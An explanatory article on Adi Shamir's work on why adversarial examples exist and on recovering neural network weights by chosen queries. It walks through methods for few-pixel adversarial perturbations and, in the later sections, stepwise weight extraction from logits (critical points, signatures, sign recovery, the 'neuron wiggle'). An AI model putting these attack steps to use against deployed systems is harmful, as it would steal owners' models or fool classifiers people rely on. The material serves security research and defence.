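# Adi Shamir on why adversarial examples exist and how neural networks can be extracted by queries

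## Adi Shamir and the neural networks he studies

Adi Shamir is an Israeli cryptographer and the Borman Professor of Computer Science at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot. He is the S in RSA, the public-key encryption scheme he invented with Ron Rivest and Leonard Adleman in 1977. RSA came to protect much of the traffic between web browsers and websites, and the three shared the 2002 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Shamir is at least as well known among cryptographers for breaking ciphers as for building them. Around 1990, he and his student Eli Biham published differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers, and applied it to DES, the US government's encryption standard at the time.

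Since 2019 Shamir has also worked on two questions about neural networks, the layered calculations behind modern image recognition and chatbots. One is why a tiny change to an input can make a well-trained network give a wrong answer. The other is whether an outsider who can only send inputs to a network and read its replies can work out the numbers inside it. He has written four main papers on these questions, all with co-authors:

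- Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, account for the fact that changing a handful of input values is enough to fool a network. The other two authors are Eyal Ronen and Orr Dunkelman.
- Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel returned to the same puzzle in 2021 with a different explanation, the "dimpled manifold model".
- Isaac Canales-Martínez, Jorge Chávez-Saab, Anna Hambitzer, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Nitin Satpute and Shamir presented a method for recovering a network's weights from its numeric outputs at Eurocrypt 2024, one of the main cryptography conferences.
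- Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, do the same for a network that gives out only the name of its chosen class. Hambitzer, Rodríguez-Henríquez and Shamir are the remaining authors, and the paper belongs to Eurocrypt 2025.

The last two papers, both from Eurocrypt, follow the general strategy of a paper that Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov presented at CRYPTO 2020. Shamir did not co-write that paper, and Carlini joined him as a co-author only on the second Eurocrypt paper.

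### What a network has in common with a cipher

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In the networks that Shamir studies, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples.

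A block cipher, such as DES or its successor AES, encrypts a fixed-size chunk of data in repeated rounds. Each round includes a linear step, which mixes the whole block and brings in secret key material, and a nonlinear step, which replaces small pieces of the block using a published table called an S-box. Carlini and colleagues point out that a neural network has the same structure. In both, the nonlinear parts (S-boxes or ReLUs) are public and the linear parts contain the secrets. The attacker chooses inputs, observes the outputs, uses them to choose further inputs, and tries to deduce the secrets.

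Differential cryptanalysis exploits this layout. The attacker encrypts two messages, x and x′, that differ in a chosen way, and follows the difference between them through the rounds. If a step adds the same secret key k to both messages, the key drops out:

(x′ + k) − (x + k) = x′ − x

Only the nonlinear steps disturb the difference in a way that depends on the key, and the attacker knows those steps exactly. The same subtraction works on a layer of a network. If W is the table of weights, b is the biases, and two inputs x and x + δ differ by a small amount δ, the difference between their results is W(x + δ) + b − (Wx + b) = Wδ. The biases cancel, leaving direct information about the weights, as long as no ReLU switches on or off between the two inputs.

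The comparison is limited because networks are easier to attack than ciphers in some ways and harder in others. Cipher designers choose S-boxes to scramble differences as thoroughly as possible. Nobody chose the ReLU for that purpose, and it is about as mild as a nonlinear function can be. A network also works with real numbers and responds smoothly, so an attacker can make a change as small as the arithmetic allows and see a correspondingly small effect. But the attacker has far more to recover from a network. An AES key has at most 256 bits, whereas the largest network that Carlini and colleagues attacked has 935,370 parameters.

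The attacker's freedom to choose inputs matters a great deal. In 1993 Avrim Blum and Rivest, Shamir's partner in RSA, studied someone who is given a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They proved that even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits such a list is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for it. (Their neurons output only a sign, unlike ReLUs.) That result does not apply to an attacker who can choose the queries. Training a large network can take months and cost millions of dollars, as Carlini and colleagues observe, yet its owners often let anyone query it for free with inputs of their choice.

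This background explains why a codebreaker would be interested in stealing networks. It explains less about the work on adversarial examples, which treats the network as a geometric object and involves no secret to find. The 2019 paper and the extraction papers both use the same fact about the shape of ReLU networks, which can be shown with two neurons.

### Linear regions

In a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, neuron A might compute max(0, x₁ − 1) and neuron B might compute max(0, x₂ − 1). A is off, with an output of zero, wherever x₁ is below 1, and B is off wherever x₂ is below 1. The lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 therefore cut the plane of possible inputs into four regions.

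Suppose the network sorts inputs into "dog" and "car". It gives dog a score of A + B and car a fixed score of 1, and it picks the class with the higher score. The raw score for each class is called a logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer changes from one class to another, so here it lies where A + B equals 1.

| Region | Logit for dog | Decision boundary in that region |
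|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | 0 | none (the answer is always car) |
| A on, B off | x₁ − 1 | x₁ = 2 |
| A off, B on | x₂ − 1 | x₂ = 2 |
| A on, B on | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | x₁ + x₂ = 3 |

Within each region, the network computes a linear function (strictly an affine one, since it includes a constant), which is why these sets of inputs are called linear regions. The functions of neighboring regions agree along their shared edge, so the output doesn't jump there, though its slope changes abruptly.

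The decision boundary is straight inside each region and bends where it enters the next. From left to right, it runs horizontally along x₂ = 2 to (1, 2), slopes down to (2, 1), and then drops vertically. Each corner lies on a line where a neuron switches. A critical point is an input at which the value entering some ReLU is exactly zero. The corners are critical points that also lie on the decision boundary, which Carlini and colleagues call dual points.

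Real networks differ from this one mainly in scale. With n inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them. The number of regions also grows rapidly. Shamir and colleagues note that as few as twenty hyperplanes can split a high-dimensional space into more than a million regions. Neurons in later layers add surfaces that bend for the same reason the decision boundary does.

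Model extraction means recovering a network's weights, or an equivalent set, by choosing inputs and observing outputs. Queries can't identify the exact original weights because different weights can give the same output for every input. For example, if neuron A computed max(0, 2x₁ − 2) instead of max(0, x₁ − 1), and the next layer halved the weight it gives that neuron, the network's outputs would not change. Queries also can't determine the order of the neurons within a layer.

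The difficulty of extracting a network depends on how much of its output the attacker sees. Carlini and colleagues describe five settings, from easiest to hardest. The attacker sees every logit, the probabilities of all classes, the probabilities of the top few classes, the winning class with its probability, or only the winning class. The last is called the hard-label setting, and with two classes it gives the attacker a single bit per query.

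The toy network shows how much information an attacker loses by seeing only labels instead of logits. If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ rises slowly from 0, an attacker who reads the logits sees the dog score stay flat until x₁ = 1 and then climb, which reveals exactly where neuron A switches. An attacker who reads only labels sees "car" all the way to x₁ = 2, and so doesn't notice the switch at x₁ = 1.

### Adversarial examples, two distances and a manifold

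An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered such examples in 2013. Shamir and colleagues illustrate them with a photograph of a tabby cat, which the image classifier InceptionV3 labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that no human viewer would notice, it labelled the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the network should output, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. By 2019 researchers had proposed a series of defences and others had broken them, and Shamir and colleagues wrote that year that the attackers seemed to be winning.

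The literature mostly uses two measures of how slight a change is. The Hamming distance, or L0, is the number of input coordinates that changed, regardless of how much. The Euclidean distance, or L2, is the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. In the toy network, the input (1.4, 1.5) gives dog a logit of 0.9, so the answer is car. Raising x₁ alone to 1.6 brings the logit to 1.1 and flips the answer, at an L0 distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 0.2. Raising both inputs by 0.1 instead also brings the logit to 1.1, but at an L0 distance of 2 and an L2 distance of about 0.14.

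With many coordinates, two changes can have the same L2 distance but very different L0 distances. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 0.28 and an L0 distance of 784, and nobody would see the change. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 distance but an L0 distance of 1.

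Doubling a change doubles its L2 length but does not affect L0. An attacker can therefore alter the same few pixels repeatedly, by any amount, without increasing the Hamming distance. The 2019 argument by Shamir and colleagues depends on this property, and they say explicitly that it does not carry over to L2. A change that is "small" in their sense may be visible, since a few pixels can change drastically.

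Each MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Nearly all points in that space look like television static. Handwritten digits differ from one another in comparatively few ways, such as slant, size and stroke thickness, and researchers commonly suppose that natural images of any kind lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. This surface is called the image manifold. The second explanation, from the 2021 paper, concerns how a network's decision boundary lies in relation to it.

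### Shamir's public remarks on AI

Most of what Shamir has said about AI outside his papers comes from the Cryptographers' Panel, a yearly discussion at the RSA Conference, a computer-security event in San Francisco. In early comments at the 2017 panel, he was optimistic about using AI for defence, where the task is to spot deviations from normal behaviour, according to Threatpost's *Cryptographers Dismiss AI, Quantum Computing Threats*. He doubted that AI could ever be used for offence, such as finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), because that took more ingenuity and originality.

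At the RSA security conference in February 2020, Shamir described two big problems with neural networks: "We don't understand why they're working so well," and "we don't understand why they're working so terribly" (Vanian, 2020, *Four takeaways from the annual RSA security conference*). The second referred to adversarial examples, his own research problem. Until researchers solved it, he said, it could be "very dangerous" to use deep networks in autonomous vehicles or in life-and-death medical decisions. *RSA 2020* (McLellan, 2020), a write-up of the same session in dialogue form, has the milder word "inadvisable" and quotes Shamir as adding that "we are now starting to understand what is going on", a year after his first paper on the subject. He was not hostile to the technology, and joked that a neural network should replace whoever ran visa processing for the US government, which had taken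 six months to give him a visa.

At the 2022 conference, Shamir had said that he was not overly concerned about AI's effects on security, according to Cisco Talos' *Threat Source newsletter* (2023). On 25 April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he told the panel, "I've completely changed my mind as a result of last year's developments." Schwartz (2023), in *RSA Cryptographers’ Panel Talks Quantum Computing and AI*, reports that he changed his mind because he now believed a program that writes perfect English and converses with people would be "misused on a massive scale", above all for social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or money. His reported remarks were about persuasion and did not withdraw his 2017 doubt about finding zero-days. In the same discussion he said that AI had delivered on its promises and quantum computing had not, according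 to Tech Newsday's *RSA’s Adi Shamir downplays quantum computing impact on encryption* (2023).

He sat on the panel again on 29 April 2025. The programme in RSAC's *The Cryptographers' Panel* (2025) began with the question of what security will mean in a world that depends on AI. In March 2026 he spoke about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Security Point Break's *Top 5 Biggest Stories at RSAC 2026* (2026) quotes him warning of an "explosive proliferation in agents" and saying he was "totally terrified by what's going on".

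Shamir's concern in 2026, according to Claw Times (2026), a little-known news site, was that an agent is useful only if it can reach all his files, appointments and personal data. "I don't even let my wife get access to this," he said. He does not cite adversarial examples or stolen weights in these later warnings.

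## Why adversarial examples exist: Shamir's two explanations and their main rival

Shamir's 2019 explanation rests on counting equations and unknowns. A network with m classes has m logits, all of which are linear functions of the input within a single region. An attacker who can alter m input values therefore has m unknowns for m equations and can usually give the logits any values. For handwritten digits, that means altering about ten pixels. But a useful change normally carries the input through many linear regions, so most of the argument by Shamir and colleagues concerns what happens at the boundaries between regions.

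### Setting every logit with a few pixels

They start with a case without a network. Suppose m hyperplanes (here m counts hyperplanes, not classes) cut the input space into cells. A list of m signs, one per hyperplane, identifies each cell, and the attacker wants to move from a point in one cell to any point in another. Each input value has a column of m coefficients, one from each hyperplane's equation. Adding c to that value adds c times the column to the m expressions whose signs identify the cell. If the signs in the column match those of the target cell, a large enough c moves any starting point into that cell. With random signs, a particular pattern appears about once in 2^m columns, so for m = 20 the attacker needs about a million input values to choose from.

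Changing two inputs lowers the number of inputs required to roughly √(2^m/m), or about 250 for m = 20, because mixing two columns in different proportions produces 2m sign patterns, and n inputs offer n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Shamir and colleagues could not prove this estimate, because pairs that share a column produce overlapping patterns. In their simulation with 250 inputs, the pairs together reached about 35% of the million cells, whereas independent pairs would have reached about 70%. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more inputs.

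For a network, m counts classes again, and the attack follows a path:

1. Take the image x under attack and any image y from the target class. Along the straight line from x to y, the network's logits trace out a path made of straight segments.
2. Choose m pixels of x and freeze the others. Within the current linear region, an m × m matrix turns changes in those pixels into changes in the logits. Inverting it gives the pixel change that moves the logits along the path.
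3. Continue until a ReLU switches or the path bends, work out the new matrix, and repeat until the logits equal those of y.

The final image has the same logits as y but differs from x in at most m pixels, because the same pixels change at every step.

The search can get stuck, though. It may cross the surface where a ReLU switches, and the change computed from the matrix on the far side may then lead straight back. There is no other direction to try if the search uses exactly m pixels. With m + 1 pixels, a line of pixel settings gives the desired logits under the new matrix, and part of that line lies on the far side, so the search can move toward that part. The extra pixel also lets the algorithm pick directions at random, which helps when its steps keep shrinking without reaching the target. Shamir and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm always gets past such stalls.

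They tested the idea on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and 95.72% accuracy. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and made 1,000 randomised attempts. Changing only those pixels could make the network classify an image of a 7 as any other digit. In their printed example, the altered 7 produces the same ten logits as a particular image of a 3, to two decimal places. The algorithm found no solution with 10 pixels.

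The eleven pixels match m + 1, but they were used to dictate all ten logits. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer needs far fewer. Shamir and colleagues cite an earlier result that one pixel is enough for most test images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The algorithm's failure with 10 pixels also doesn't show that every other algorithm would fail.

A larger limitation is that the argument lets pixels take any real value, including ones far brighter than white, so it can't explain invisible changes like the one that made a network classify the cat as guacamole. It also assumes full access to the weights and infinitely precise arithmetic, and Shamir and colleagues claim no practical advantage for the attack. But the argument applies however the network was trained, so they expect such examples to survive adversarial training, the standard defence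 of training on attacked images.

They left open whether a similar argument could work for Euclidean distance. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi write in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) that Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham built on Shamir's paper in 2020. Daniely and Shacham found adversarial perturbations that were small in Euclidean distance, but only for networks with random weights and sharply narrowing layers. Trained networks are not random, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi point out.

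### The dimpled manifold

Shamir's other explanation centers on training and, unlike the first, uses Euclidean distance. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, object to the usual drawing of two clusters of points separated by a line. In that drawing, changing a cat image enough for it to be classified as guacamole means moving it most of the way to the guacamole cluster, which should be a long distance.

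Shamir and his colleagues illustrate their explanation with a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. The sheet represents the image manifold, and red and blue training points lie on it in clusters. When they trained a small network on data like this, the boundary was nearly horizontal, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. It stayed very close to the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones.

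They propose that this happens in two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, training pulls the randomly oriented boundary close to the manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it pushes shallow bumps into the boundary so that each training example ends up on the correct side. Training penalizes mistakes only on the manifold, so the network's confidence can change steeply in the direction perpendicular to it. With a steep gradient in that direction, shallow dimples are enough to classify the examples correctly.

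If this is right, an adversarial perturbation is a step up or down from the sheet, and it is tiny because the boundary is close. It looks like noise because it runs roughly perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole images, with its length spread over many pixels. The regions above and below the sheet contain vast numbers of inputs that the network labels cat or guacamole but that look like neither. Adversarial training moves the training examples off the sheet, so the network has to make deeper dimples. These take more work to make, and their sharper bends can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

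The low-dimensional pictures show both phases clearly, but the evidence from photographs is weaker. When a ResNet50 (a common image network) was trained on CIFAR10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell over the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the two phases, but Shamir and his colleagues note that the distance was already quite small before training began, which left little room for the clinging phase to reduce it.

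### Patterns that predict but break

The main rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With labels y of +1 or −1, and f shifted to average zero, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature therefore helps predict the label on unaltered images but not on attacked ones. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns these features along with ones people recognize, such as ears and tails.

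In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. In a more surprising experiment, they perturbed each training image slightly until a network placed it in another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since an image that still looks like a cat might be labelled guacamole. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) cites their result for CIFAR10 when the target was always the next class in the list, which was 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations must contain real, predictive features of the target class.

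Shamir and colleagues interpret the experiment geometrically. Suppose the original boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole up by 2ε, and swaps the labels. The new network is therefore trained on a "cat" 2ε above each original guacamole. It puts its boundary ε below that "cat", which is where the old boundary was. The same reasoning applies at the cats, so the two networks classify ordinary images the same way.

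This works well with one vertical direction, but real images have thousands of off-manifold directions, and the explanation requires the new network to use the same ones as the old. Shamir and colleagues haven't explained why the two networks would agree. Such agreement would also make adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, and they list this transfer as their main open problem.

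Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. Under one Euclidean attack they succeeded 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% carried over to a freshly trained network, against 82.5% for ordinary perturbations. He then repeated the wrong-label experiment. A new network trained on images with ordinary perturbations scored 33.2% on correctly labelled images, while one trained on images with his perturbations learned almost nothing and scored 2.8%. His images had also crossed the first network's boundary, so crossing the boundary is not enough for a new network to learn from wrongly labelled images.

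Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause, and that his result strengthened the link between transfer and features.

Others doubted how much of the accuracy came from non-robust features. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left the images unperturbed, kept only the 18,768 that a half-trained network got wrong, and used its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy. He argues that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information is features, and that Nakkiran's images also carried a network's labels but training on them gave no such accuracy. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines another version of the experiment, which reached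 88% accuracy, and attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of that to faint traces of robust features.

Shamir and colleagues call their account complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues. They match off-manifold directions with non-robust features, and directions along the manifold with features that people notice. The two groups disagree about adversarial training, however. Ilyas and colleagues think it makes a network rely on different features, while Shamir and colleagues think it deepens the dimples in the decision boundary but otherwise leaves the boundary much the same.

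### Checking the distances against chance

The dimpled model predicts that networks develop large gradients perpendicular to the manifold. To test this on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They then divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. A high ratio, R, means the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

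But almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. The authors derive that a random direction gives a ratio of about √(n/k). Only the CIFAR10 ratio is above this chance level and supports a preference for off-manifold directions. The ratios for MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are below it. The authors suggest that the MNIST ratio is low because the digits may be too easy, but they don't comment on the low ImageNet ratio.

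They also confined an attack to the manifold and found that it had to travel 364% to 623% of the normal distance. The following calculation, which uses the paper's figures but is not from the paper, suggests that this result is not separate evidence.

Suppose the classifier is linear near the image, the correct class leads by a margin g, and the gradient of that margin is w. The shortest successful change has length g/‖w‖. An attacker confined to the manifold can use only w_on, the part of the gradient that lies along it, and needs a change of length g/‖w_on‖. This is longer by a factor of ‖w‖/‖w_on‖, which is again R. For a random gradient, this factor is √(n/k). By the same reasoning, the on-manifold part of an unrestricted perturbation should produce 1/R² of the full perturbation's effect on the logits.

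| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Estimated manifold dimensions, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Ratio for a random direction, √(n/k) | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Measured ratio, R | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Measured on-manifold distance, as a multiple of normal | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| On-manifold share of effect predicted by 1/R² | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
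| Measured on-manifold share of effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |

The three measurements follow R closely, so they are largely the same result in different forms. They show that adversarial perturbations lie mostly off the estimated manifold and that perturbations confined to it must be larger, but both would also be true of a network whose gradients ignored the manifold. Only the CIFAR10 results support the model beyond chance, and that support is modest.

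The estimate of the manifold is also rough. By the paper's figures, the average ImageNet reconstruction was a distance of 38.8 from its image, while a typical adversarial change had a length of about 0.15. Directions measured that far away may be a poor guide to the manifold near the image.

The low-dimensional experiments are unaffected, since chance can't explain a boundary lying flat against a sheet in three dimensions. A random gradient is also still a flaw, because off-manifold directions carry no information about the class and an ideal classifier would ignore them.

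### Directions that training never touches

Odelia Melamed, who also co-wrote the dimpled manifold paper, and her colleagues offer a reason why networks don't ignore directions perpendicular to the data. They study a two-layer ReLU network whose training data lie exactly in a flat subspace of dimension k, and they train only its first layer. Gradient descent adjusts each neuron's weights by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights' components in those directions keep their random starting values.

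This leftover randomness makes the network sensitive in directions where the data never vary. With h hidden neurons, of which a are active on a given input, the off-subspace gradient is very likely to be at least

√( (a/h) · (n − k)/(2n) ).

That value is about 0.5 when half the neurons are active and k is much smaller than n, however large n is. A typical input with values around 1 has length about √n, so the change needed to fool the network becomes smaller relative to the input as n grows. Under further conditions, moving in one fixed direction flips the answer for any input in the subspace, though the size of the step varies.

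The theorem fits near-chance ratios better than clinging does, because the network starts with steep perpendicular gradients and training leaves them unchanged. The theorem also suggests remedies. Melamed and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, both reduce the off-subspace gradient. In an experiment on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-subspace and unrestricted attacks harder but barely affected attacks within the subspace.

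The result about flipping answers holds only when there are far more off-subspace directions than neurons. For inputs the size of an MNIST image, this allows at most three hidden neurons. The gradient result has no such restriction, but real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, and the paper leaves curved manifolds as an open problem.

Other tests of the off-manifold idea have given mixed results. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports an experiment in which the off-manifold hypothesis could explain 92% of successful attacks. But *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, and concluded that leaving the manifold may not be a perfect explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that perturbations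 mostly avoid the directions in which the training data vary most. Directions of moderate variance contribute more individually, and dimples might lie there, but the result does not directly show the manifold's shape.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. They start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many overlapping features together until the small errors add up. On this view, the wrong-label experiment works because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

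Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could only estimate superposition indirectly and couldn't change it to see the effect on robustness. They therefore call it a major factor but can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, is similarly cautious about treating superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

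Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, return to a geometric explanation. They study all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, most of which look like static. For an ordinary CIFAR10 network, samples from this set spread over about 3,060 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class spread over about 20. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of the space, every dog image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, the lowest with about 250 dimensions.

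Part of that correlation probably comes from the method. Salvatore and colleagues start each sample as random noise and alter it until the network is confident. A tiny alteration is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples are still nearly random noise, which spreads over every dimension.

Their samples from robust networks are harder to dismiss. In the most robust networks, sampling for a few classes turned pure noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Adversarial training had evidently changed how these networks respond far from any natural image, which is more than we would expect from Shamir's deeper dimples.

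## Recovering a network's weights from its numeric outputs

As the toy network showed, an attacker who can read a network's logits can see where its neurons switch. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to build an attack that recovers the weights of small ReLU networks. But for most network shapes, the attack needed a brute-force search to find one last bit of information about each neuron. Shamir and his co-authors set out to eliminate that search.

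The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. It also assumes that the attacker can send any input and read the output at full 64-bit precision.

### From kinks to weights

The attacker starts with a straight line through input space. Along it, the network's output is a chain of straight segments, and each kink between segments is a critical point of some neuron. To find a kink, the attacker measures the output and its slope at two points on the line and calculates where the two segments would meet if there were only one kink between them. If the actual output there matches the predicted value, the kink is at that point; otherwise, the attacker splits the interval and tries again.

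The slopes on either side of a kink reveal the neuron's weights. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights 2 and −3 for inputs x₁ and x₂, and the rest of the network multiplies its output by 5. The other neurons contribute slopes of 7 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

| Direction | Slope with the neuron off | Slope with the neuron on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| x₂ | 4 | −11 | −15 |

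Subtraction removes the other neurons' contributions, much as it removes the key in differential cryptanalysis. Dividing one difference by the other then removes the unknown factor of 5 and leaves −1.5, the ratio of the two weights. This gives the neuron's signature, (1, −1.5), which is its weights up to an unknown multiplier. The bias can then be calculated, up to the same multiplier, because the value entering the neuron is zero at the critical point.

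Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. They "peel off" that layer and attack the second as if it were the first. Because they can no longer change the layer's inputs one at a time, they nudge the network's input in random directions, calculate how each nudge changes what reaches the second layer, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights.

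About half the neurons in the previous layer are off at a given critical point, which hides the weights attached to them. One critical point might yield the partial signature (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and another (1, 2, ?, ?, 5). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, so the attacker assumes both points belong to the same neuron, then rescales and combines the signatures into (1, 2, ?, 3, 5). This matching also helps sort critical points by layer. Carlini and colleagues expected points from deeper layers to give inconsistent signatures, so they kept only signatures that recurred.

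Rounding errors accumulate with depth. An error of about one part in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. To reduce the error, Carlini and colleagues used the rough copy of each layer to predict more critical points, found the true points nearby, and fitted the weights again.

Their largest network had 100,480 parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. They extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, and the copy's output was never off by more than about one part in 30 million. The deeper networks were much smaller, with 4,020 parameters for two hidden layers and 1,110 for three.

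### Why the signs were expensive

The signature (1, −1.5) fits both a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and one with weights −2 and 3. Both switch at the same inputs, but each is active where the other is inactive. The next layer's weights can compensate for a wrong positive multiplier, but a wrong sign changes what the network computes, so the attacker must find the sign of every neuron before peeling off the layer.

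This is easy if the attacker fully controls the layer's input. They keep every other neuron's value fixed and move the target neuron's value up and then down from zero. The output changes only when the move turns the neuron on. But the attacker must be able to move the layer's input in at least as many independent directions as the layer has neurons, and inactive neurons in earlier layers remove many of those directions.

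Without that control, Carlini and colleagues guessed the signs of an entire layer at once. They then checked whether the known critical points of a neuron in the next layer all satisfied one linear equation, as they must if the guess is right. This attack needs a manageable number of queries, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible combinations of signs.

### Three replacements for the search

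*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023), which Shamir co-wrote for Eurocrypt 2024, replaces the search with three methods for different layers. All three run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

For the first two layers, the attacker finds the neurons' signs by solving a system of equations. Close to any input, a small change in the output is the sum of the changes in the layer's neurons, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient that measures the neuron's effect on the output. The attacker can calculate each neuron's change from its signature, up to an unknown multiplier. With 256 neurons, 256 small changes to the input give enough equations to solve for the coefficients. If a neuron's coefficient is zero, the neuron is off, so the value entering it must be negative.

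The equations need as many independent directions as there are neurons. In the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested, the 3,072 inputs provided more than enough for the 256 neurons in the first layer. For the second layer, the attacker can usually find an input at which all the first-layer neurons are on. Deeper layers have too few directions. At a typical input, the attacker could move the first layer's output in about 127 independent directions and the second layer's in about 80, and the number settled at about 68 from the fourth layer onward.

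For the middle layers, the attack uses a method called the "neuron wiggle". The attacker picks a small input change that moves one target neuron's value as much as possible, by pushing the layer's input along that neuron's weight vector, or as close to it as the available directions allow. The attacker doesn't need to know the weight vector's sign, since reversing the vector only reverses the push.

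The attacker starts at a critical point of the target neuron and applies the wiggle forwards, then backwards. The target turns on in only one direction, while the combined effect of the other neurons is the same size in both. The attacker guesses that the target is on in the direction where the output changes more.

| Target's contribution | Contribution of the rest | Size of change, target on | Size of change, target off | Guess |
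|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | right |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | wrong |
| 1.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 1 | right |

The guess is always right when the rest acts in the same direction as the target. When the rest acts in the opposite direction, the guess is right only if the target's contribution is more than twice as large as the rest.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the test at 200 critical points for each neuron and take the majority result. Different points switch on different neurons in the later layers, so the contributions vary. If the other contributions help the target as often as they oppose it, each guess is right at least half the time, and more often if the target is sometimes strong enough to outweigh opposition. The majority can then be right even for a weak target. This matters because, by the paper's rough estimate for random weights, having d directions for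 n neurons reduces the target's strength relative to the other contributions to √(d/n), or about half for 68 directions and 256 neurons.

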